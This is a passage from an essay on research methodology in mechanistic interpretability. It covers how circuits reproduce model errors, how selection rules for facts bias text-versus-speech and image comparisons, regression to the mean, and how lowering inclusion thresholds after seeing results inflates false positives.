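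An average logit difference is even less sensitive. Suppose that on each error the model puts the wrong name ahead by 0.5, while the circuit puts the correct name ahead by 0.5. These disagreements change the average over all prompts by 0.009, about a quarter of a percent of 3.56.

Scoring a circuit against the model's own answers shows how well it reproduces the model's errors only if agreement on those errors is reported separately. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's mistakes as targets and reports 99.00% agreement for the published IOI circuit, but that figure is an average over 100 test prompts. At an error rate of 0.9%, there is roughly a 40% chance that a sample of 100 contains no errors. If the circuit agrees with the model on around 15% of its errors, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 errors, or about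 22,000 prompts.

Researchers already knew that a good average can hide bad cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits diverged most from their models. For IOI, the divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the model's averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64, and the worst cases often involved a "kiss" or a "necklace". The circuit for comparing years did better, matching the model's top answer even in its ten worst cases. Zhang and colleagues add that the IOI circuit and the model disagree disproportionately often on prompts the model gets wrong.

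When wrong answers are rare, an average can hide how much worse a circuit is at reproducing them than correct ones, but their rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemma 2 2B got 38.4% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong in the data that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits. A circuit that kept 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

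Circuits don't always reproduce the model's correct answers more often than its errors. On docstring, where the model fails about 35% of the time, the EAP-IG circuit under mean ablation reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. The gap between the two rates can also shrink because the circuit matches the model less often on correct inputs. Switching the hand-built docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation cut its gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct inputs dropped from 77.1% to 47.2%.

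### Getting the errors back

One possible remedy is to give errors more weight during the search for a circuit. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ACDC on IOI, assigning half of the total weight to errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At these rates, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors across their pool of 100,000 prompts, but about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

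In a two-answer task, making the circuit output the wrong name more often can also raise error agreement. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated parts with activations from error prompts, the circuit reproduced more errors, but adding a constant to the score of the subject's name did at least as well. An improvement in $A_{\text{err}}$ therefore needs to be compared with the effect of this kind of shift before it is credited to a recovered mechanism.

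Their more careful repair does have such a comparison. Starting from the hand-built circuit, they searched for omitted heads at particular token positions whose return would reproduce errors without disturbing correct answers, and ended up adding 63. On a held-out set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, they found:

| Version of the circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on correct inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
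| Hand-built circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| With 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |
| With a constant shift towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.93% |

Random additions with matching structure reached 17% to 41% on errors. So the selected heads carry information about *which* prompts the model gets wrong, and neither a constant shift nor a larger circuit provides that information.

The repaired circuit recovers 137 errors but loses agreement on 106 correct prompts. Correct prompts are so common that a drop of just 0.41 points affects that many. Overall agreement rises from 98.6% to 98.7%, and someone who saw only that number would conclude that the 63 extra components made no difference. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, the drop was 0.85 points, above the limit of 0.5 that Zhang and colleagues had set for the search. The repaired circuit also has more than three times as many components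 as the original, so it gains some of its accuracy by being a less simple explanation.

The missing heads seem to let the object in the sentence change how strongly the model suppresses the subject's name. One failed prompt says that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and that "Courtney gave a bone to", and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the 137 recovered errors, Zhang and colleagues changed what the added heads read at the object's position, as if the object had been a "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of them, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when they held the S-Inhibition heads at their earlier values. A separate route through first-layer heads, which changes how later heads retrieve the correct name, reproduced 35 of the 137 errors by itself.

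The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed ignores the object and only finds the repeated name and outputs the other name. Mean ablation also averages over prompts with different objects, so it removes most of what an excluded head could pass on about a particular object. The examples with kisses, necklaces and perhaps keys suggest that the object matters, although the studies measured different kinds of failure and did not establish which of its properties is responsible.

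### Near-ties and margin matching

A more mundane explanation for at least part of the gap is that a model's errors may be mostly near-ties, where the top two candidates have almost the same score. Ablation changes all the scores a little, which can reverse a near-tie whether the model was right or wrong. A low $A_{\text{err}}$ might then reflect close decisions in general.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by margin matching. The margin is the difference between the model's highest and second-highest candidate scores. They paired each error with a correct prompt whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's, and compared agreement within these pairs.

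For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, with 2% of connections kept, the gap disappeared after matching. Agreement was 80.0% over all correct prompts but only 46.7% over the matched ones, compared with 54.9% on errors. If anything, the circuit reproduced errors slightly better than equally close correct answers. For Gemma on ARC-Easy, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three of the larger circuit sizes. For subtraction, only 20 of 56 errors could be matched, too few to say much.

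The result was different on IOI, where all twelve combinations of circuit and ablation that Zhang and colleagues tested still had a gap in agreement between correct prompts and errors after matching. Matching kept 805 of the 884 errors. The hand-built circuit under mean ablation agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit's gap shrank from 57.4 points to 39.5.

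Matching prompts on the size of the margin still doesn't rule out a general tilt towards the correct answer. Suppose the correct name leads by 0.3 on one prompt and trails by 0.3 on another, and the circuit adds 0.5 to the correct name everywhere. The correct name then leads by 0.8 and 0.2, so the circuit reproduces the model's correct answer but not its error. The comparison with a constant shift is better evidence against this explanation, because undoing such a tilt recovered few errors for the same loss of correct answers.

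### When it is right to study only successes

Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful. This is hard to dispute when the model always fails. GPT-2 small got none of their addition problems right, so a study of how it adds such numbers would have no successful addition to explain. Wrong answers are also not part of what a study is trying to estimate if it asks how a model recalls a fact when it does recall it.

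*Query Circuits* (2025) draws a related distinction between explaining how a model implements a skill and explaining how it answered one particular prompt. A researcher studying a skill can reasonably set aside cases where the model failed to use it, but a researcher explaining a particular answer cannot, because wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones.

Mueller and colleagues build the same choice into their circuit scores. One score rewards finding components that improve performance, and the other rewards matching the model's behaviour, even when that behaviour is undesirable. They consider both goals valid. But both scores use average logit differences, so a circuit can do well on the second without reproducing the model's errors. On ARC-Challenge, despite the gap described above, Zhang and colleagues' circuits for Gemma scored 0.05 on the second score, where 0 is perfect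 and random circuits score around 0.7.

An explanation derived almost entirely from correct answers can even predict failures. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. The prediction held, though they concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on them.

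Successes alone can't show why the model succeeds on one prompt and fails on another, because that requires comparing the two. A component that is active in every correct case may be just as active in the failures, as Cheang and colleagues found for errors that depended on the subject of a query. Components outside the circuit may also be active in the correct cases, favouring the wrong name but too weakly to change the answer. The circuit is then enough to produce the right answer, but it doesn't contain everything that influenced the decision.

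A study restricted to successes can claim only that the circuit's components are enough to reproduce the model's choices on prompts it answers correctly, given the stated prompt type, scoring rule and ablation. Causal tracing results likewise apply only to the facts that pass the inclusion threshold, including any the model gets right by guessing or using a shortcut. Success on correct prompts doesn't show that the model uses the circuit to do the task, or that a fault in the circuit causes the model's errors. For those claims, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting $A_{\text{ok}}$ and $A_{\text{err}}$ separately at several circuit sizes, with the number of prompts behind each. They regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

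## How should facts be chosen when text is compared with speech or images?

A model that accepts speech or images as well as text may recall a fact in one modality but not in another. For instance, it may complete the written prompt "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome" but answer wrongly when the same prompt is spoken. Anyone comparing the two modalities has to decide what to do with such facts, and there are four main rules for this. The table applies them to an invented example of 100 facts, of which the model knows 60 in text, 30 in speech and 25 in both.

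| Rule | Facts traced | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known in each modality separately | 60 with text, 30 with speech | How does recall work in each modality when it succeeds? |
| Known in both | The same 25 with text and speech | Does the model process a fact differently when it can recall it either way? |
| Known in either | The same 65 with text and speech | How much does modality matter across everything the model can recall somehow? |
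| Known in one but not the other | 35 known only in text, or 5 known only in speech | What goes wrong when the model has a fact but can't recall it from this input? |

Using a separate list of facts for each modality mixes differences between the facts with differences between the modalities. The invented model from the first section recalls type A facts mainly through layer 15 and type B facts mainly through layer 30. If 80% of the text list is type A but only 30% of the speech list is, recall will seem to peak at layer 15 for text and layer 30 for speech, even if the model handles every fact identically in both modalities.

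Requiring a fact to be known in both text and speech removes this problem because each fact is compared with itself. However, this rule keeps only the easy facts, which can't show why the other 35 facts known in text fail in speech. The "either" rule keeps those 35, but their speech traces will be weak simply because the model gets the spoken prompts wrong. The fourth rule is the right one for a study of failures, ideally with the facts known in both as a comparison group.

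Researchers can also use a mixed procedure, selecting facts in text alone and then testing them in both modalities. In the invented example, they would trace 60 facts with speech even though the model can answer only 25 of them from speech.

### The weak speech traces in SpiritLM

Modica and colleagues made separate lists of the facts SpiritLM knew in text and in speech. With text input, the traces were nearly identical to those of Llama 2, the text-only model SpiritLM is built on. With speech input, they were much weaker and more diffuse, though some effect remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues took this as a sign that the recall mechanisms carry over only partially from text to speech.

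The strength of this evidence depends on which facts the paper traced with speech. The paper doesn't report the length of either list or how far the two overlap, and it doesn't link to its code. The caption of its main figure gives 754 prompts for both modalities. Two different lists are unlikely to have exactly the same length, so one list probably served for both. But it's unclear whether that list held the facts known in text or the facts known in both modalities. If it held the facts known in text, the model may have been unable to answer most of the spoken prompts. If it held the facts known in both, speech gave weak traces even when the model answered correctly, which would be much better evidence of a different mechanism.

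The master's thesis behind the paper, *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models* (Modica and Landin, 2025), largely settles this. It lists 754 facts known in text and only 70 known in speech. Modica and Landin traced speech input on both lists. The table shows the average total effect, which is the drop in the right answer's probability, in percentage points, when they added noise to the subject.

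| | 754 facts known in text | 70 facts known in speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text input | 49.0 | not reported |
| Speech input | 1.9 | 16.9 |

The number in the paper's caption matches the text list, so the published speech traces most likely come from facts selected in text. At least 684 of those 754 facts (91%) aren't on the speech list. Because only 1.9 points were lost on average, restoring a state could recover very little, so weak traces were almost inevitable.

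That average may also hide two very different groups. The thesis doesn't report how many facts are on both lists. If all 70 speech-known facts are also on the text list, they account for 70 × 16.9 = 1,183 of the roughly 754 × 1.9 = 1,433 points lost, or 83%, and the other 684 facts lost an average of less than 0.4 points each.

However, selection is probably only part of the explanation. Changing the list raised the total effect ninefold, but Modica and Landin found that restoring individual states still had very small effects. Input length may be one reason. Spoken prompts averaged 63 tokens and written ones 10, so a single restored state may carry a smaller part of the subject. Modica and Landin suggest three other possible reasons: the noise, errors in matching speech to words, and meaning lost when the model turns audio into tokens. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

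The most useful result to add would be the table's empty cell, which is the loss for the 70 speech-known facts with text input. The losses of 16.9 and 49.0 points come from different facts as well as different modalities, so the difference between them can't be attributed to speech. If the 70 facts also lost about 50 points with text input, that would mean speech weakens the effect even for facts the model can recall from speech. If they lost only about 17 points, the difference would seem to come from the facts.

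There is also some doubt about the lists. The thesis reports that SpiritLM's accuracy on Known, which has 1,209 prompts, is 73.86% with text and 11.00% with speech. That would make 893 and 133 correct answers, considerably more than 754 and 70. Modica and Landin describe the criterion as the same and don't explain the difference. Known also leans towards text from the start, because its facts come from tests of a text-only model.

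A spoken prompt can also fail before recall begins. Modica and colleagues generated the recordings with a text-to-speech system, and a small speech recogniser transcribed them with a word error rate of 19%. The recogniser probably caused some of those errors, as proper nouns are hard to transcribe. But SpiritLM may have misrecognised some names as well, and the selection rule can't separate those failures from cases where the model recognised the name but failed to recall the fact.

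### Facts that differ only by luck

A model's answers vary, so some facts end up on one list and not the other by chance. Suppose a researcher collects five independent answers per fact in each modality, and counts a fact as known if at least four are correct. Let $p$ be the fact's true accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers the model would give over a very long run. The chance of passing is

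$$P(\text{at least 4 of 5}) = 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

| True accuracy | Passes with a threshold of 4 | Passes with a threshold of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 34% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 94% |

The threshold therefore changes how large a modality gap appears. If the model's true accuracy on every fact is 0.8 in text and 0.6 in speech, the share of facts counted as known will be 40 percentage points lower in speech with a threshold of 4, but only 26 points lower with a threshold of 3.

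A fact with a true accuracy of 0.8 in both modalities has no gap between them. It still passes in text and fails in speech with probability 0.737 × 0.263 = 0.194, which gives it the label "known in text only". It gets the opposite label, "known in speech only", equally often. It passes in both modalities 54% of the time and in neither 7% of the time.

The mislabelled facts will also seem to have a large gap between text and speech. On the answers used to select them, the facts labelled "known in text only" average 89% correct in text (they all scored 4 or 5) and 55% in speech (they all scored 3 or less). If the researcher collects five new answers in each modality, both averages return to 80%. This is regression to the mean. Cases chosen because a noisy measurement came out unusually high or low tend to be less extreme when measured again, because the luck that got them chosen doesn't repeat.

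In practice a list will mix real gaps with lucky ones. Imagine 1,000 facts with a true accuracy of 0.8 in text. For 800 of them the accuracy in speech is also 0.8, and for the other 200 it is only 0.2. The rule labels about 301 facts "known in text only", and 155 of those have no gap. Here is what the researcher would measure on these 301 facts:

| | Correct in text | Correct in speech | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
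| On the answers used for selection | 89% | 38% | 51 points |
| On new answers | 80% | 51% | 29 points |

Selecting facts on one set of answers and measuring the gap on another removes this bias. The 29-point gap is an unbiased estimate of the average gap among the selected facts, while the 51-point gap also includes the chance variation that got them selected.

New answers don't correct the labels, though, and about half of the 301 facts still have no gap. Leaving a space between "known" and "not known" can give a cleaner list, for example by requiring at least 4 correct answers in text and at most 1 in speech. In the same invented population, this rule selects about 109 facts with a real gap and only 4 without one. But it misses 37 of the 146 facts with a real gap that the first rule found, and the study's results no longer cover facts with moderate gaps.

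Selecting facts by their text answers alone creates a smaller bias. Facts with a true accuracy of 0.8 in both modalities would average 80% in speech but 89% in text on the answers used for selection, an apparent gap of 9 points. Measuring text accuracy on new answers would remove this gap.

What counts as a new measurement depends on the source of the random variation. If a researcher samples five answers to one fixed prompt, the model's internal states while reading the prompt are the same every time, so chance in the sampling can put the wrong facts on the list but doesn't inflate their traces. Variation in the wording or recording can affect both selection and tracing. For example, an unusually clear recording of the word "Italy" could produce both a correct answer and a stronger trace. To guard against this, the researcher has to select facts using one wording or recording and trace them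 using another. This is also necessary with greedy decoding, because asking the same question twice returns the same answer.

### Repairing answers the model got wrong

Regression to the mean matters most in studies that select failures and then try to fix them. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many of these connect an image encoder to an existing language model, called the backbone, through a small adapter. The researchers investigated why such models often recall fewer facts from images than their backbones do from text.

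Their explanation is that recall from an image takes two steps, because the model must identify what the image shows before it can look up a fact about it. If recognition happens in the middle layers, it finishes after the early MLPs that the backbone uses for recall have run.

They tested 14 models on questions such as which country a pictured glacier is in. The model first had to name what was in the image, and they discarded the question if it got that wrong. This separates failures of recognition from failures of recall, which the SpiritLM experiments couldn't do. For the remaining questions, they compared the model's answer from the image with its backbone's answer from the written name. Models without a separate backbone answered both versions themselves. They continued until each pair had 1,000 valid questions. Of the 14 models, 11 did worse with images.

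The identification rule is sensible, but it gives each model a different set of questions. For Pixtral-12B it excluded about 24% of examples. Venhoff and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand, saw no bias towards particular subject areas, and considered the exclusions unproblematic. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B, which appears twice as a backbone, suggest some caution. It answered 41% of the questions correctly when paired with LLaVA-MORE and 36% when paired with Llama 3.2 Vision. Since the language model was the same, the difference presumably comes from the questions. For example, a model that recognises more obscure things will keep harder questions. Each comparison between a model and its backbone remains fair, but comparisons across the 14 models are less reliable.

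To locate recall, Venhoff and colleagues sampled 100 correctly answered examples for each vision-language model and each backbone, in effect using a separate list for each. They used attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients. The backbones had two important sites, one in the early layers at the tokens naming the entity and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last token. Three LLaVA models had only the late site. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which recalled facts from images about as well as from text, had both.

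This result fits the two-step explanation, but lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern. Saynova and colleagues found that guesses also depended on late layers at the last token. Guesses also make up a larger share of the correct answers when accuracy is low. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 19% of the questions correctly from images, and its backbone answered 30% correctly from text. If each model could correctly guess 8 of every 100 answers from the question alone, guesses would make up 42% of the correct answers from images and 27% of those from text.

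Venhoff and colleagues also had evidence that doesn't depend on correct recall. They trained simple classifiers on each layer to identify what an image showed. They used 2,500 images, which they hadn't filtered by whether the model could answer a question about them. The classifiers did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well throughout in Gemma and Qwen. This supports late recognition in the LLaVA models even if guesses affected the earlier comparison.

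The repair experiment used the fourth rule. For each of the three LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly and the vision-language model had answered incorrectly. They copied MLP outputs for the entity's name from the backbone into the early layers of the vision-language model. An image has no tokens that spell out a name, so they used gradients to pick the position where the copied outputs should do most to move the model towards the backbone's answer. They compared this with two alternatives, and report these averages across the three models:

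| Intervention | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- |
| Backbone outputs at the position chosen by gradients | 35% |
| Backbone outputs at a random position | 16% |
| Back-patching (the model's own later states copied into earlier layers) | 13% |

Without the random baseline, 35% would be hard to interpret. The model had answered all of these questions incorrectly, so its score could only rise from 0%. Some of its errors were probably near-ties, and almost any disturbance might tip a few of them towards the right answer. Even rewording the questions without patching anything would probably have corrected some answers. Random patching shows how much improvement comes without careful placement, which leaves 19 percentage points for the choice of position. With 300 questions, this difference is unlikely to be sampling error (a rough 95% interval runs from 12 to 26 points). The difference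 between random patching and back-patching could easily be chance.

It's less clear that all 19 points come from supplying the model with missing knowledge. The random baseline also copies the right entity's outputs, so part of its 16% may be real recall, in which case subtracting it would understate the effect. But the search for a position targets the backbone's answer, which is correct on all these questions because of how they were selected. Some of the search's advantage may come from finding whichever position best promotes that answer. A useful control would run the same search with outputs copied from a different entity. If that also corrected many answers, much of the gain would be due to the search.

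Venhoff and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and plotted the one that performed best. Reporting only the best result tends to overstate the effect, as does trying several thresholds. Performance peaked at fairly similar ranges across the models, so the result is less likely to be luck, but testing the chosen range on a new set of failed questions would have given a less biased estimate.

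A test on failures alone also can't show whether the repair would improve the model overall. Across 1,000 questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B gets 190 right from images and its backbone gets 300 right from text, so there are at least 110 questions that only the backbone answers correctly. If there are exactly 110 and patching corrects 35% of them, the model gains 38 or 39 correct answers. If patching also made a fifth of the 190 correct answers wrong, the model would lose the whole gain.

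Their other remedy doesn't have this limitation. They asked each model to describe the image and reason about it before answering, and reran the whole benchmark, including the questions the model had already answered correctly. Accuracy rose from 28% to 37% for LLaVA-1.5 13B but fell from 19% to 18% for LLaVA-1.5 7B, a drop that a test of only the earlier failures could not have shown.

### Selecting in text and testing with images

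Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, used a stricter rule on seven vision-language models. They wrote each question in two versions, one that names the subject ("Stonehenge") and one that only refers to the image. They kept a question for a given model if it met three conditions:

1. The model identifies the subject of the image.
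2. The model answers the named version correctly while also seeing the image.
3. The model *fails* the unnamed version when it sees an uninformative picture, such as a black square or random pixels.

The second condition makes this a version of selecting in text alone, since the model must know the fact when given the name but doesn't have to know it when given only the image. The third removes questions whose answers the model can guess from the wording, which Venhoff and colleagues didn't do. On average, 792 image-question pairs remained for each combination of model and dataset. The number ranged from none for one InstructBLIP model on landmarks to 1,556 for GPT-4o mini on everyday objects. Ashok and colleagues left out combinations with fewer than 100.

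On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time with the named version and an uninformative picture, and 42.05% of the time with the unnamed version and the real image. The gap was widest on a task involving simple sums with a handwritten digit (98.66% versus 31.28%), even though the models had already identified the digit.

The model had answered every one of these questions correctly during selection, so its accuracy at that stage was 100% by construction. Accuracy fell to 84.70% when Ashok and colleagues replaced images that the model shouldn't have needed with uninformative ones. Some of the original images may have helped after all, or the replacements may have been distracting. But some of the original answers were probably only narrowly right, in which case any change of input would have turned a few of them wrong, as in regression to the mean. Whatever the cause,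 the visual score should be compared with 84.70%, which gives a gap of about 43 points, rather than with the 100% guaranteed by selection, which would give a gap of 58.

Two features of the rule may still favour text. First, it admits facts that the model only just gets right when given the name but excludes those it only just gets wrong, and the unnamed version gets no similar advantage. Second, the third condition removes guesses based on the question's wording but can leave in guesses based on the name. For example, one question asks which city the Gateway of India is in, and the name alone narrows the answer to Indian cities. The image gives no such hint unless the model connects it with the name. Neither feature seems likely to explain a gap of 43 points, but both would make the gap look somewhat larger than the difference in recall.

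Ashok and colleagues then compared successful and failed recall from images within the selected set for one of the models, LLaVA with a Vicuna 7B backbone. This is a good use of facts that the model recalls only from text, because the comparison group consists of facts it recalls from both text and images. When recall from the image succeeded, the model's final answer started to gain probability in earlier layers than when it failed. This fits the account of Venhoff and colleagues, although a high-confidence answer may emerge earlier for other reasons.

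They could also have used their dataset to check for regression to the mean. They used greedy decoding, so repeating a question exactly would have returned the same answer, but they had paired each question with five different images of its subject. They could have applied the selection rule to two of the images and measured recall on the other three. For text, a second wording of the named question would have served the same purpose.

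## What goes wrong when the threshold is changed after the results are seen?

Even when a researcher sticks to one rule, the wrong facts can end up on her list by chance. If she changes the rule after seeing the results, she creates another opportunity for a chance finding. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A researcher wants to know whether restoring a particular middle-layer state has a different effect with text than with speech. She sets an inclusion threshold of 80% (4 out of 5) in both modalities, and only 40 facts pass. For each fact, she subtracts the indirect effect with speech from the indirect effect with text. The mean difference is 3.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and is not significant. She then lowers the threshold to 60% (3 out of 5), traces the 40 extra facts this lets in, and tests again.

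| Threshold | Facts | Average difference | Standard error | z | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40 | 3.0 points | 1.90 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 80 | 2.8 points | 1.34 | 2.09 | 0.037 |

The new facts have a slightly smaller average difference than the old ones (2.6 points), so the result became significant only because the standard error fell. All the numbers in her paper are correct, and she reports that text and speech differ (p = 0.037) for facts the model gets right at least 60% of the time.

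### A good reason and a bad one

Forty facts may well have been too few. If the true difference is 3 points, a study with 40 facts has about a 35% chance of detecting it, and a study with 80 has about a 61% chance. If she had counted the qualifying facts before tracing any, and lowered the threshold because there were only 40, her test would have kept its 5% error rate, because the count doesn't indicate whether the effects differ between modalities. The lower threshold would still have changed her estimand, but she could have stated the new one.

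In the example, though, she already knew that p was 0.11. If she would have published had the first 40 facts given p = 0.03, then sample size wasn't the real reason, because she would have considered 40 facts enough.

Researchers can change a threshold in good faith. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who add participants to a small study and test again, often believing this is a legitimate way to increase power. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* explains the harm by imagining many labs studying an effect that doesn't exist. The labs without a significant result collect more data, and some of their true negatives become false positives. The labs with a false positive have already stopped, so nothing offsets the increase. Lowering an inclusion threshold adds facts to a study in much the same way. A fallback rule written before tracing ("if fewer than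 60 facts pass at 80%, use 60%") would have removed the doubt about the researcher's motive.

### The error rate for nested sets of facts

Suppose text and speech don't differ at all, and a researcher runs five independent tests at the 5% level. The chance that at least one is significant is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

This is too high for five thresholds, because the sets of facts are nested and the tests therefore tend to agree.

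To see how much they agree, let $d_i$ be the difference between modalities for fact $i$, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The strict threshold admits $n_1$ facts, and the loose one admits those and some others, $n_2$ in total. The two test statistics are

$$Z_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n_1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} d_i \qquad Z_2 = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{n_2}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_2} d_i$$

Only the shared facts contribute to the covariance of the two sums, which is therefore $n_1\sigma^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

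$$\text{corr}(Z_1, Z_2) = \frac{n_1\sigma^2}{\sigma\sqrt{n_1}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1}{n_2}}$$

With two thresholds, the chance of at least one false positive depends on how many facts the second one adds:

| Facts under the strict threshold, as a share of those under the loose one | Correlation | Chance of at least one false positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.32 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 8.3% |
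| 80% | 0.89 | 7.1% |
| 95% | 0.97 | 6.0% |

The second row applies to the researcher in the example. The last row applies to the team from the first section that chose between 190 and 200 facts, so its second chance raised the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

Clinical trials have the same structure when doctors analyse the results every few months and each analysis includes all the earlier patients. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had analysed the results of 33 while the trial was still running. He also tabulated the error rates for repeated tests at the 5% level, with an equal number of new patients before each test. The same rates apply to lowering a threshold if each step down admits the same number of new facts. Three thresholds give an error rate of 10.7% and five give 14.2% (0.11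 and 0.14 in Pocock's rounded table). Ten thresholds, which would need at least ten sampled answers per fact, give 19%.

Pocock's remedy was to use a stricter significance level for every test: 0.0294 for two tests, 0.0221 for three and 0.0158 for five. The researcher's p-value of 0.037 would not be significant at the level for two tests. Pocock gave the example of a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, supposing that the doctors had planned five analyses. At the last analysis, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference is significant at 0.05 in a single test, but not at 0.0158. The method works only if researchers decide in advance how many tests they will run.

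These rates are the same whether the researcher starts with a strict threshold and loosens it or starts with a loose one and tightens it, as one scientist interviewed by Liu and colleagues had done. Either way, the researcher gets a finding if any of the thresholds gives one.

The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero at every threshold, that facts are independent and equally variable, that the samples are large enough for the normal distribution to apply, and that she would accept a difference in either direction. It also assumes that chance variation in which facts are admitted doesn't affect their traces. Real studies will break some of these assumptions. For example, facts with low accuracy may have smaller and less variable effects. Adding them would then change the test statistic less, and the error rate would be lower than in the table.

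Dependence between cases can cause a much larger error than any in the table. If a study includes several prompts per fact but treats them as independent, its standard error may be half what it should be. This would happen with PRISM's exact-recall prompts if the correlation within a fact were 0.5. A test at the nominal 5% level would then give a false positive 33% of the time, even with a single threshold fixed in advance.

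### Layers, metrics and scoring rules

Scoring rules don't always produce nested sets. If a model continues "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome, not Milan", it passes the rule that Rome must come before any other capitalised word but fails the rule that it must name no other city. "Italy's largest city, Rome" does the reverse. When two sets overlap in $n_{12}$ facts, the same derivation gives a correlation of

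$$\frac{n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

If each rule admits 60 facts and 45 pass both, the correlation between the two results is 0.75, and choosing the better one raises the error rate to about 8.1%.

A researcher who changes the layer or the metric measures something different about the same facts. This is like measuring several outcomes in a psychology study and reporting the one that gave a significant result. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated this and found a false-positive rate of roughly 40% with ten uncorrelated outcomes, and a lower rate when the outcomes were correlated. Larger samples didn't help, because each test has a 5% false-positive rate at any sample size. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, give a rate of 34% for ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.2, using one-sided tests.

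Trying several layers as well as several thresholds can raise the false positive rate further. Suppose the researcher tries three equally spaced thresholds at each of four layers. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁴ = 36%. Each layer builds on the hidden states of the one before, so the tests are correlated and the true figure is lower, though no lower than the 10.7% for a single layer. Corrections such as Holm's and minP can account for this, but only if she includes every combination she tried.

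Critics of early circuit research have also objected that a large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, and some early papers presented a few that seemed to make sense without correcting for how many the researchers had looked at. If a researcher examined 200 meaningless groups of neurons, and each had a 5% chance of suggesting a convincing explanation, she would find about ten convincing explanations by chance. The choice of task raises a similar concern, because papers often don't explain why the researchers chose one task over another.

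Choosing examples can be reasonable, because they help readers understand an idea and exploratory research has to start somewhere. A claim that one particular circuit exists also doesn't depend on how many others the researcher looked at, provided she tests it on evidence she didn't use to choose it. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by ablating everything outside it, a test the circuit could have failed. Choosing examples is harder to defend when a paper generalises from them to the whole network, or from one task with a tidy circuit to tasks in general. Readers then need to know how many candidates the researchers examined and how many they dropped.

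### How much a second chance matters

Ulrich and Miller think people blame too many failed replications on practices like these. A second chance to find an effect also helps when the effect is real, so true positives increase along with false ones. They calculate the share of significant results that are false as

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi\,(1-\beta)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of tested effects that are real, $\alpha$ is the error rate when there is no effect, and $1-\beta$ is the power, meaning the chance of detecting a real effect.

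In the constructed example, suppose real differences are always 4 points. One planned test on 80 facts has an error rate of 5% and a power of about 85%. Testing 40 facts first and adding 40 more only if necessary has an error rate of 8.3% and a power of about 86%. The share of significant results that are false is then:

| Tested effects that are real | One planned test | Threshold lowered after a failed test |
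| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 35% | 46% |

The share of tested effects that are real matters more than the lowered threshold. Nobody knows what that share is in mechanistic interpretability. It is probably high when a researcher tests whether a layer that looks crucial has any effect at all, and lower when she looks for subtle differences between modalities.

Ulrich and Miller also simulated researchers who try up to five ways of removing outliers, which is the closest of their cases to changing an inclusion rule. Trying several rules instead of only the first always increased the share of false results when the data contained no real outliers, but sometimes slightly reduced it when there were some. So excluding bad cases, such as recordings with failed word alignment, can improve a study even if the researcher thought of the exclusion late. Moving the threshold from 4 to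 3 correct answers seems less likely to do so.

Their conclusions are about replication rates and cover at most eight attempts per study. They still advise against the practice because it raises error rates above the stated level. Someone reading a single paper has more reason to worry about these higher error rates than about the average across a field.

### Effects that look too large

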